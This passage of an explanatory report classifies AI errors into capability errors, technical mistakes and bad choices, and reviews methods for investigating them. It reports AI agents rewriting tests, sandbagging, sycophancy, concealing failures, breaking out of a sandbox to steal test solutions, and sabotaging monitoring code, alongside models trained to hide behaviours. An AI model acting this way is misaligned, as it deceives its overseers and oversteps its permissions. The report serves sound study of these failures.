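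To check whether difficulty explained the whole result, the researchers split the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer runs were much less consistent, although accuracy was similar in both groups. A critic on the forum LessWrong accepts the correlation but offers another explanation in *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can be made to support more. The effect would then come from the questions, not the models. This doubt is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it.

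Averaging several answers to the same question can remove a model's inconsistent errors, but not a false belief that it holds in every run. When up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question were combined, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is of little use for many agents, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

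The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy, and Llama 3 did not follow it. Accuracy improved with size in both cases.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper presents bias as the sign of a misaligned system, one that consistently pursues the wrong goal. RobertM objects to this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). The best example is an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, and the researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it consistently.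 But as RobertM points out, the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is not evidence of what they were inclined to do.

This objection seems right, and it also applies to the exam questions. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in 30 runs has most likely learned something false, and Hägele and colleagues think the training objective was close to the intended one on their tasks. So bias can come from a capability error, a bad choice or a repeated technical fault. Variance can also occur when a question involves values. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers in almost every run.

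RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence". A model with a tiny bias and a variance a thousand times larger would count as almost completely incoherent, even if it hardly ever made an error, while a broken program that always prints the same thing would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that some of these criticisms were correct and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name.

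Another critic, in *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure lumps together agents that lose track of information during a long job, agents that never look for information they need, and agents whose values are wrong. The critic proposes restoring the lost information just before the decision, much like restoring Yue's instruction after compaction. If the agent then acts correctly, it had the ability to do so. The critic expects lost information to explain most of the variance but ran no experiments to test this.

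### Proving that a system could have done it

The alignment researcher Jan Leike sets out a simpler scheme in *What is the alignment problem?* A system has the capability if it could do the intended task, and it is aligned if it does the task as well as it could. When a system fails, the cause is a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. Showing that a system is misaligned therefore requires showing that it could have done the task, which Leike thinks is generally very hard if the system doesn't do it.

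Leike gives the example of a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question. She may not know the answer, or her employer may have told her not to give it, and the caller can't easily tell which from outside the call centre. A reader commented that the systems in Leike's examples may be perfectly aligned with someone other than the person complaining. If the representative is following instructions, she is misaligned with the caller but not with her employer.

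Leike's term "alignment problem" covers more than bad choices. One of his examples is a computer that restarts without saving a file. He counts this as an alignment problem because the computer was able to save the file, but if a bug caused the restart, it would be a technical mistake as defined here. Proof that a system could have done the task rules out a capability error, but the investigator still has to find out whether the system made a technical mistake or a bad choice.

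Proving that a system could not have done better gets harder as tasks get harder. Leike is most concerned about tasks whose results people struggle to evaluate. If a model gave 2 right answers out of 100 on such a task, nobody could pick them out, so a tester might conclude that the model had no ability.

### Abilities that a test does not show

A model might also have an ability and deliberately not use it. If it gives wrong answers on purpose because it is pursuing some goal other than the task, it has made a bad choice. But its answers can look exactly like capability errors, and a tester who mistakes them for real ones will think the model weaker and more trustworthy than it is.

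More runs will not necessarily show whether a model could have done better. A model could perform below its ability in the same way every time, which would look like bias, or in different ways, which would look like variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their need for well-defined right answers limits what they can measure about hidden objectives, and RobertM complains that their paper largely assumes deceptive models away.

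A very low score can sometimes reveal an ability. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets only 10 right. A model guessing at random would do that badly less than once in 7,000 tests, so this one almost certainly has some information about the answers. The score doesn't show that the model failed on purpose, because some wrong options may match a common misconception or the answer key may be wrong. A score near 25 could come from a model that doesn't know the answers or from one that is deliberately hiding what it knows.

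Success at a harder task can also be evidence that a system could have done better. If a chess program keeps reaching positions where it can give checkmate in one move, but resigns each time, it is hard to believe that it lacks the skill to win. This evidence isn't always reliable, because a model that writes good software but miscounts the words in a sentence may really be bad at counting.

Success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. A model that repeatedly succeeds well above chance has the ability being tested, provided it didn't already have the answers or submit work that only looks finished. A failure shows only that the prompts and tools used did not bring the ability out, so a test score is best read as a lower limit on what the model can do, and a verdict of "capability error" is always somewhat provisional. The verdict becomes more convincing as more people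 try to elicit the ability and fail, especially if they are motivated and have enough time.

### Where machine errors fall

A lack of knowledge is often easier to recognise in a person than in an AI system because of the person's other mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people tend to make errors at the edges of their knowledge. These errors also cluster, so a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus. Tiredness and distraction make errors more frequent in fairly predictable ways.

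Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors don't follow these patterns. The errors seem to come at random across subjects, and a model may be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. It might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. An employer who sees a new bookkeeper handle difficult accounts can assume she knows what money is, but can't safely assume the same of a model that handles them.

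Their claim about randomness is probably too strong. Hägele and colleagues found that accuracy fell on questions that made models reason for longer, and that different models tended to reason longest about the same questions. Reasoning length had little to do with the subject categories people had assigned to them. So the errors cluster around a kind of difficulty that those categories don't capture.

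Some odd model behaviour also resembles human behaviour. Schneier and Sanders note that small changes in wording can change a model's answer, as pollsters find with people. Some models also retrieve information better from the beginning and end of a long document than from the middle, perhaps as people do, and training on more examples of finding information in long texts seems to reduce this. Asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers is a remedy that works better with models, because few people would tolerate the repetition.

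These differences make success on similar tasks weaker evidence of an AI system's ability than of a person's. If a junior doctor adjusts the doses of five drugs for kidney disease, her supervisor can reasonably expect her to check a sixth. An AI assistant that handles the same five correctly may still lack the rule for the sixth, so the hospital needs to test the assistant on that drug too.

Comparing systems' patterns of error may reveal more than comparing their scores. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that accuracy alone can falsely suggest that two systems have the same knowledge or process information alike. If two systems are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.64 + 0.04). If the share is much higher, they probably have some weakness in common.

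But the paper also warns that coarse statistics of this kind can hide useful differences. A doctor and an AI assistant might both order 50 mg for the same kidney patient, the doctor because she misread the chart and the assistant because it lacks the rule. The statistic would count this as agreement, although the doctor made a slip and the assistant made a capability error. To find such differences, the paper explores a general typology of errors for people and machines, and it recommends examining a system's other behaviour as well as its errors.

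## Bad choices: when the system could have known and done better

The hospital assistant makes a bad choice when it has the kidney rule and the patient's record but orders 50 mg anyway because querying the order would leave it open. The error counts as a bad choice only if the assistant could have ordered a safe dose or queried the unsafe one, had access to the facts that made 50 mg wrong, and wrongly ranked closing the order above the patient's safety.

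"Choice" here only means that the system selected one option when it could have selected another. A chess program chooses its moves in this sense. The word doesn't imply that the system is conscious or deserves blame.

An error is a bad choice only if the system could have made the right decision, which is sometimes easier than doing the task. An agent that can't repair a program can still report that it failed. If it instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, the failed repair is a capability error, but rewriting the tests is a bad choice.

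### Wrong probabilities and wrong weights

Ignorance and bad ranking can lead to the same act. For example, suppose that closing an order at once earns 1 point, harming a patient loses 100 points, and a full dose has a 0.2 probability of harming a patient with kidney disease. The expected harm to such a patient is 20 points, so the assistant should query the order.

An assistant without the kidney rule might act as if the probability of harm were 0.001. The expected harm is then only 0.1 points, so it places the order. Another assistant might have the right probability but act as if the severity of the harm were only 2 points. The expected harm is then 0.4 points, so it places the order too. The pharmacist can infer from the order only that the probability of harm multiplied by its severity came to less than 1 point.

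An investigator can separate the two explanations by giving the assistant the same order when nothing depends on closing it. If the assistant then queries the dose, it had the relevant knowledge, but the reward for closing orders was outweighing it. If it still orders 50 mg, ignorance becomes more likely.

A language model probably doesn't calculate anything like this. The "weight" it gives to a goal summarizes how it trades that goal off against others, and is different from the weights inside the network. An investigator therefore has to infer the ranking from several decisions, or from other evidence about how the system reached one of them, which makes the third condition the hardest to establish.

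### Aristotle's harms and Bosk's surgeons

Aristotle similarly sorts the harms people do to one another in Book V, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A harm nobody could reasonably have expected is a misfortune. A harm someone could have expected, but caused in ignorance and without malice, is a mistake. One of his examples is a man who throws something at another, meaning only to prick him, and wounds him. A harm someone causes knowingly is an act of injustice.

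The lorry that overturned in front of the dispatcher's van was a misfortune, and her decision to take the ring road was still right. Aristotle's category of mistakes includes both technical mistakes and capability errors, because he asks whether the person was ignorant, not whether a lapse or a lack of skill caused the ignorance. His category of acts of injustice is the closest match for bad choices.

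He also separates the act from the person's character. Someone who strikes another in anger acts unjustly but isn't necessarily an unjust person, whereas someone who does it by deliberate choice is. Investigators of AI systems need similar caution. If the assistant overrides the kidney rule in 3 runs out of 100, it makes a bad choice in those 3, but 3 overrides are much weaker evidence of a settled priority than 90 would be.

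The sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months observing surgeons in training at an American teaching hospital and found that surgeons care a great deal about this difference (*Forgive and Remember*, 1979). A trainee makes a technical error when he works conscientiously but lacks the skill the operation requires. He makes a normative error when he fails in the duties of his role, for example by hiding a complication from the senior surgeon. Bosk also described errors of judgement, where the trainee picks the wrong treatment, and "quasi-normative" errors, where he ignores a senior surgeon's personal way of doing things.

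Senior surgeons forgave technical errors fairly readily, as long as the trainee admitted them quickly and didn't keep repeating them. They were much harsher about normative errors, even when the patient came to little harm. This makes sense because a surgeon who hides one complication makes all his other reports less reliable, and his seniors depend on those reports to supervise him. The same is true of an AI agent that conceals its failures.

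Bosk's "technical error" mostly refers to failures of skill, so many of his examples would be capability errors as defined here. He also describes what one group of surgeons forgave, which doesn't settle what anyone should forgive. A hospital may reasonably be stricter with an AI system that lacks skill than with a trainee, since the trainee usually improves with practice.

### Google DeepMind's dividing line

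Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind also divide harms by what the system knew. They call an AI system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system did not know that its output would lead to harm, they call the harm a mistake. For example, it would be a mistake if an agent running a power grid overloaded a transmission line and caused a blackout because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.

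They attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, so their term includes both capability errors and technical mistakes. The grid agent may be unable to tell from the line's readings that the line is failing, which is a capability error, or a software fault may have lost the maintenance notice, which is a technical mistake. Another of their examples is an AI system that took a sarcastic remark seriously and recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza. This was a capability error if the system can't recognise sarcasm, and probably a lapse if it usually can.

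Some of what Shah and colleagues call mistakes aren't wrong decisions under the definition used here. Suppose a user asks for a joke and the system makes one about death, with no way of knowing that the user is at a funeral. The joke causes harm, but the decision to tell it may have been reasonable given the information available. Aristotle would have called this a misfortune. Making systems more capable, the first remedy Shah and colleagues mention, would do little here, because a more capable model wouldn't have known about the funeral either.

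They use "know" very broadly. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it has an "intrinsic reason", a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, and the designers would not endorse that reason. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to detect the factor, even if the system cannot put it into words. They compare this to a person's unconscious biases.

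One example is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When users said whether they liked an argument before asking a model to comment on it, the model's assessment agreed with them 80% of the time. If the same model assesses the argument accurately when the user gives no opinion, it has the skill but gives too much weight to the user's approval. This is a bad choice even if nothing in the model resembles an intention to flatter.

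But the broad reading also includes cases that look like ignorance. Shah and colleagues count incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons. Suppose the assistant learned a false kidney rule from an outdated textbook. Its 50 mg order then has an intrinsic reason that the developer would not endorse, so on a literal reading the order is misaligned. Yet the assistant had no better information and could not have found the right dose however careful it was. In this report the order counts as a capability error, to be fixed by training on a better textbook.

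The two schemes also use different standards. If a developer wants its assistant to hide missed doses from inspectors, an assistant that complies isn't misaligned on the Google DeepMind definition, because it does what its developer intends. It still makes a bad choice by the norms of medicine. These differences are understandable because Shah and colleagues group risks by the safeguards each one needs, which won't necessarily explain a single wrong decision. They also point out that their groups can overlap and leave gaps.

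### Recklessness and negligence

A system that puts the risk of harm at 20% is aware of the risk without being certain that harm will follow. Criminal law has long dealt with people in this position. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, ranks four states of mind from most to least culpable. People act purposely if they aim to cause the result, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. For both recklessness and negligence, the conduct must also fall far below what the law expects of a person in that situation.

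The assistant that sees a 20% risk and orders 50 mg anyway would be reckless under the Code. On a narrow reading of the Google DeepMind definitions, it would have made a mistake, because it did not know that the patient would be harmed. The broad reading probably avoids this result, since a disregard for risk is an intrinsic reason that designers wouldn't endorse. It seems clearer to say that recklessness can be a bad choice, because the assistant knew the relevant fact, which was the risk, and gave it too little weight.

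A machine is reckless only if information about the danger was in its input or in the model and played some part in producing the output. The mere presence of a warning somewhere in a long context is not enough. The machine must also have had a safer option, and the risk must not have been worth taking. For example, an assistant may be right to give a dying patient the only effective drug despite a 20% risk of side effects.

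Negligence is more complicated because the system never identified the risk. Suppose the assistant orders a full dose without opening the patient's kidney results. One patient in 20 has kidney disease, and a full dose harms 20% of those patients, so the overall risk of harm is 1%. If each harm counts as a loss of 100 points, skipping the results loses an average of 1 point per order. If the delay from opening them loses only 0.1 points, the assistant should open them every time.

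The category depends on why the system didn't open the results. If it skipped them because it gives speed too much weight, it made a bad choice about checking. If it opens them in 99 runs out of 100 but missed them this time, it made a technical mistake. If it can't tell which results bear on the dose, it made a capability error. Calling the conduct "negligent" describes how far it fell below the standard but doesn't identify the cause.

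A charge of negligence also requires someone to compare the system with. The Code compares the actor with a reasonable person in the same situation, but nobody has agreed on what a reasonable AI system would notice. A hospital could compare its assistant with a competent pharmacist, but the assistant may read 10,000 records without tiring and still miss something obvious to any pharmacist. In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested that courts should ask two questions about negligence: whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken, and whether the accused could have taken them, given his own mental and physical capacities. The second question is very close to the test that separates a capability error from a bad choice, and evaluators can investigate it for an AI system by testing that system.

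The Code also covers people who avoid finding out. Where a crime requires knowing that a fact exists, being aware of a high probability that it exists is enough, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't. An agent about to delete a database might find several signs that customers are still using it, then delete it without running the one command that would settle the question. It would be odd to excuse the agent just because it never confirmed what nearly all the evidence indicated.

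### When ignorance results from an earlier wrong act

Sometimes a system doesn't know something only because of what it did earlier. The philosopher Holly Smith analysed the human version in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He sincerely believes that the treatment is right, but he would have known better if he had read his medical journals. Smith calls the failure to read them the "benighting act", because it leaves him ignorant, and the treatment the "unwitting act". He is clearly to blame for not reading the journals. It is much less clear whether he is also to blame for the treatment, because he was trying to help the baby in the way he thought best.

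One argument for blaming the doctor only for neglecting the journals is that another doctor may have neglected them just as badly but never treated such a baby. The two seem equally careless and differ only in luck. But people hold a drunk driver responsible for the crash as well as the drinking. Aristotle mentions lawmakers who doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have avoided getting drunk.

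An AI agent can put itself in a similar position. Suppose the assistant turns off the pharmacy's alerts at nine because they slow down its orders. At eleven, it therefore doesn't receive an alert about a patient's kidneys, and it orders 50 mg. Turning off the alerts was a bad choice if the assistant could see that some of them would matter. The order is harder to classify. If the assistant could easily have turned the alerts back on, the information was still available and the order was wrong too. If it couldn't, the order may have been reasonable given the information it still had, and the investigator has to trace the error back to the decision to turn off the alerts.

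This counts as culpable ignorance only if the same system performed both acts, the earlier one (the benighting act) was wrong given the facts available at the time, and it caused the ignorance. An agent that works through a long job can meet these conditions. If a model lacks the kidney rule because its developer left medical texts out of the training data, the first condition fails, because any benighting act was the developer's and the model had no part in it.

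Whether an agent is to blame for acting without an instruction can depend on how the instruction was lost. If the software cut Summer Yue's instruction when it shortened the conversation, the agent that deleted her inbox wasn't responsible for its own ignorance. But in many agents the model writes the shortened version itself. If a model left out an instruction to wait because waiting stood in the way of finishing, the loss would result from a bad choice, though there is no evidence that this happened to Yue. Biased reasoning, or reading evidence in the way that favours what one is already doing, raises the same problem. Each biased step leaves the system with a more convenient picture of the facts, and its later decisions may look innocent to an investigator who considers only that picture.

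### Working out the right answer and doing something else

Philosophers use the Greek word *akrasia*, or "weakness of will", for acting against one's own better judgement. A model appears to do this when it writes down the right action and then takes another. The best measured example is ambiguous, although this might seem the easiest kind of bad choice to recognise because the model plainly had the facts.

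In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave language models a game with several buttons, each with its own unknown average payout. The player gets 50 presses and tries to collect as much as possible. A greedy player, who always presses the best button found so far, may never discover a better one. A standard strategy called UCB (upper confidence bound) corrects for this. It adds a bonus to each button's average payout so far and presses the button with the highest total. In the textbook version, the bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times that button has been pressed.

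For example, after 20 presses, a button that has paid 0.5 on average over 10 presses gets a bonus of 0.77, for a total of 1.27. A button that has paid only 0.3 on average over 2 presses gets a bonus of 1.73, for a total of 2.03, so the strategy picks it. Buttons that the player has never pressed come first.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, to write out this strategy, calculate the values and act on them. Over 64 games, 87% of its written calculations gave the right button. But when the calculation was correct, the model pressed the button it had calculated was right only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). These two buttons can differ only when the calculated one is still untried, so the model repeatedly worked out that it should try a new button and then didn't try it.

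Schmied and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap" and describe it as an inability to act on knowledge, which would make it a capability error. Some of their other results support a narrower reading, that the model could use information about payouts fairly well but didn't explore enough to gather it. When the researchers had every button tried at the start, the same model came close to matching UCB. They also trained models further with extra reward for pressing untried buttons, and the share of buttons explored rose from 50% to 70%. The training may have changed how much weight the models gave to exploring, or it may have taught them a new habit.

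The calculation was also not quite the model's own judgement, since the prompt told it which strategy to use. The model may have pressed familiar buttons out of habit. To show that this was a bad choice, an investigator would need some sign that the model preferred a likely payout now to finding out more, such as reliably pressing the button its calculation favoured when the presses paid nothing. Without such a sign, a technical mistake or a capability error explains the result at least as well. Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models. They expect the findings to apply to larger ones but did not check.

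### Broken rules and harmful results

Neither a broken rule nor a harmful result is a reliable sign of a bad choice, though an investigator who can't observe a system's priorities may look for one of them instead. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, point out that whether a system follows a norm and whether it does harm vary independently. Following the norm "be honest" can do good, as when a system discloses information openly, or harm, as when it reveals a friend's secret. Breaking a norm can also do good, as when a system is disloyal to its user by reporting fraud, or harm, as when it conceals something to protect a reputation.

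The system that reveals the friend's secret makes a bad choice if it could foresee the hurt and gave it too little weight, even though it followed a rule. The system that reports the fraud may have made the right choice. The hospital assistant makes a bad choice if it skips a required allergy check to save time, even when the patient turns out to have no allergies.

Nguyen and colleagues use "misalignment" only for cases where a system breaks a norm, does harm and justifies the act by self-interest. They trained one copy of each of three small open models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, from a collection based on Reddit discussions, and another copy on reversed versions of those rules. The copies trained on the reversed rules tended to justify concealment as a way to protect the user or avoid bad consequences, whereas the original models tended to appeal to safety and openness.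 A system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's request, could suppress or bring out this pattern.

This is some evidence that training can change what a model gives weight to without removing its knowledge, since changing the instructions brought the other pattern back. It is weaker evidence about why the models acted as they did, because a written justification may not describe the real cause of a decision. The researchers accept this and treat the justification as the account an auditor would receive from the system, whatever happened inside it.

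The study also shows that whether a choice counts as misaligned can depend on which norm the scorer treats as the reference. In one group of dilemmas, a personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding an addiction or spending from a partner, and must either conceal this or reveal it. Either choice follows one norm and breaks another, because the user has a claim to privacy and the partner has a claim to the truth. Under the paper's definition, a system is misaligned only if it breaks the reference norm. But the paper's "misalignment rate" counts the cases where the system enforces a norm and may do harm by it, such as by revealing the secret.

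### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

Laboratory dilemmas don't show how often agents knowingly overstep in ordinary work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has collected cases in a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which had 44 entries in June 2026. The catalogue includes incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

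METR scores every incident on two scales, overreach and deception (*Progress Report*, 2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, such as by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or picking a method because it was less likely to be detected. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest is for those that resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, then ranked the incidents within each tier.

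Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

These counts don't measure how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those it considered most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last 2 anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes as well as how its models behave. METR also acknowledges that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

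Most of the entries are probably bad choices, since METR looks for agents that knowingly acted against the user's intention. Deception strengthens the case, because an agent that hides what it did very likely had information that the user would object. But the catalogue would leave out an assistant that backdates a record because the ward manager asked it to, since that is what its user intended, and most negligent agents, since they didn't know that they were overstepping. An agent that defied its user to report a fraud could also meet the criterion, even if it made the right decision.

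METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took overreaching or deceptive steps to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Agents therefore seem to make many of these bad choices when a task exceeds their ability.

The total of 44 is probably too low by now, because companies have disclosed more incidents since June, including several with Anthropic's Claude models that appear in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts up to 5 November 2026, contains no announcement of a larger edition.

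In the best known of the later incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder, they carried out roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days to steal test solutions instead of solving the tasks. METR (2026) examined the agents' reasoning and found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. The incident therefore meets the condition about available facts unusually well. At least one agent considered the same attack, judged it malicious and stayed out. If it ran on the same model as the agents that joined, its refusal is good evidence that they could have refused too.

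## How investigators tell the three apart

Investigators rarely have as much evidence as METR's reviewers had about the attack on Hugging Face. They usually start with one harmful action and a log. It helps to run the tests below in order, because skipping one can make later results misleading. For instance, if the hospital assistant never received the patient's kidney results, its failure to mention them isn't evidence about its priorities.

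### Fix the standard and the moment of decision

The investigator first writes down which standard the decision failed and when the system made the decision. For the 50 mg order, the standard might be the doctor's intention. The investigator considers only the record on file when the assistant placed the order, not a kidney result that arrived an hour later.

Experimenters can do this in advance. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. For each environment, they described the exact act that would count against the model, such as hiding a particular message from a chief executive. A second language model then checked every run for that act. They call these acts "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", which would imply a cause they had not yet established.

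When an agent has taken hundreds of steps, the decision that mattered is harder to locate. It may have come long before the harm, as when the assistant turned off the pharmacy's alerts at nine and ordered the wrong dose at eleven. One way to find it is *resampling*, or rerunning the model from a chosen point in the recorded run to see how often it acts the same way. Suppose an agent deletes a database at step 200. If it does so in 90% of reruns from step 150 but only 5% of reruns from step 100, something between those two steps made the deletion likely. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a blog post on investigating such incidents, suggests searching long runs roughly this way. Halving the interval each time would narrow 256 steps to a single step in eight rounds, though each round needs many reruns.

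Investigators first check whether the decision met every standard that applied when the system made it. If it did, the investigation can end, because only the outcome was bad. If it didn't, this test can't identify the cause.

### Check what went in and what came out

Next, the investigator compares the text the model received with the true record, and the command it issued with what the other software did. If the doctor's 5.0 mg reached the assistant as 50, the investigator can correct the figure and run the assistant again. If it now orders 5 mg, the bad input caused the error.

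An investigator can recreate an agent's run only if somebody kept the necessary records. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the minimum as the full message history and copies of the file system. Even these may not be enough, since the agent may have used outside services whose replies nobody can reproduce. The post suggests having a language model simulate those services. In the case of Summer Yue's inbox, a copy of the agent's context after compaction would have shown whether her instruction was still there.

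A technical fault doesn't always fully explain an error. An assistant that received "50" might still have had enough information in the rest of the record to question it. A clean log rules out only the faults it would have recorded.

### Check whether the system could have done better

If the inputs and outputs were sound, the investigator repeats the task, changes the wording and tries other ways of eliciting the right decision. The choice of method matters. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports tests in which agents were asked to fix a bug that didn't exist, so the right decision was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did this in 61.5% of cases at its lowest level of reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, about 7 points either way, and changing the prompt helped more.

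An investigator who had only let the model think for longer might have concluded that it couldn't tell when there was no bug. The paper's explanation is that agents need to be told that doing nothing is an acceptable result. This is plausible, but such a prompt also gives the agent a hint, so the investigator should test it on real bugs too. If the agent also leaves those alone, the prompt has only made it less likely to act.

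If a model reliably succeeds at a version of a task, investigators can rule out a capability error on that version. Repeated failure is weaker evidence of a capability error, because the model may be hiding its ability. Neither result shows why a capable system made the original mistake. UK AISI makes the same distinction in *Investigating models for misalignment*, where it says that establishing whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance is much harder than measuring what it can do.

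### Look for signs that the system registered the harm

The most direct sign that an assistant knew its decision was wrong is a remark in its chain of thought. If the assistant writes that 50 mg is far too high for this patient and then orders it, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. But the chain of thought may leave out some of what drives the assistant, so such a remark is stronger evidence of knowledge than its absence is of ignorance.

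Concealment is another sign, because a system that hides an act probably had information that someone would object, but this sign can mislead. When Anthropic's testers planted false defamatory material about the company in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, the model made up different results, which looked like deception. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a closer look showed that the model had treated the material as a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to take control of a model. Its training had taught it to ignore such text. An investigator who began with a list of ordinary human motives would probably not have thought of this explanation.

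An investigator can also ask the system why it acted, but the answer is weak evidence because the model produces it afterwards, from the text in its context and the wording of the question. In one set of tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes cheated by reading a file that contained a secret number. When researchers continued the same run and asked whether this had been legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time. When they showed it the whole run from outside and asked the same question, it never said yes. The second result shows that the model could recognise the violation, but we can't infer from either answer what it registered while cheating.

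Training can also stop models from confessing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one hidden behaviour from a list of 14, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit it. None of them confess when asked directly. So a denial shows little unless the investigator knows that the model would have admitted the behaviour if it had it.

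Some evidence suggests that a model's ratings of itself can reflect how harmful it is. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4.1 models that became broadly harmful after further training on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. The models rated themselves as more harmful without seeing examples of their own behaviour, and their ratings recovered when more training made them safe again. The harmfulness of their outputs, the harmful intent they stated and their ratings of themselves were strongly correlated, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. However, the researchers' summary, *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, leaves open whether the models were examining themselves or had learned both a harmful character and how that character describes itself. Other models retrained to be harmful have called themselves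 aligned while producing harmful output.

These ratings also concern a model's general tendencies, but an investigator wants to know why the model ordered 50 mg on Tuesday. The model's confession can suggest a cause for her to test, and it deserves more weight if it contains something she can check, such as the location of a file nobody knew about.

### Change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes

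The last test is to change the situation experimentally, since each explanation predicts which changes will affect the behaviour. If a model deletes messages because its instructions were unclear, clearer instructions should stop it. If it deletes them to avoid being switched off, removing that threat should have more effect. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* adds the example of monitoring. If the model deletes just as many messages when it knows people are watching, being watched probably plays little part in its decision.

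One rerun is rarely enough. If an agent misbehaves in 13% of runs, ten reruns will all be clean about 25% of the time (0.87 to the power of 10), even if nothing has changed. With 30 reruns, the chance falls to under 2%.

A change can also affect more than the investigator intended, or fail to remove what she meant to remove. A third problem is that two causes may be able to replace each other, so an investigator who removes only one may wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. Researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to watch a whole population, and in 65% of runs the model added a warning to the email. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%. But after the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, including signs that the email misrepresented the company,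 the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception and similar behaviour have read too much into what models do, partly because the studies' causal tests were too weak. They also argue that decisions about releasing or regulating models need stronger evidence.

### Model forensics

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues tried to turn such experiments into a regular method in *Why Did My Model Do That?* They start from an imagined case in which a company catches its coding agent putting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. The agent might be plotting against the company or might be confused, and the two explanations call for very different responses. The researchers first called such investigations "model incrimination", but a later version of their post uses "model forensics", which better fits a procedure that can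 also clear the model.

The research paper *Model Incrimination* presents six practice environments in which agents do something worrying, and a two-step procedure for investigating why. Investigators first read the chain of thought to collect hypotheses about what drives the behaviour, then test those hypotheses, mainly by changing the environment. This procedure allows for a chain of thought that is sometimes unfaithful, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to test it. Investigators can't check their conclusions against a known correct answer, so the paper's standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments. The experiments need to be independent because five that all fail if the model realises it is being tested are worth little more than one.

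The group uses "misalignment" and "mistake" the way Google DeepMind does, so it mainly asks whether the system knew it was violating the user's intent.

### A lazy coding agent

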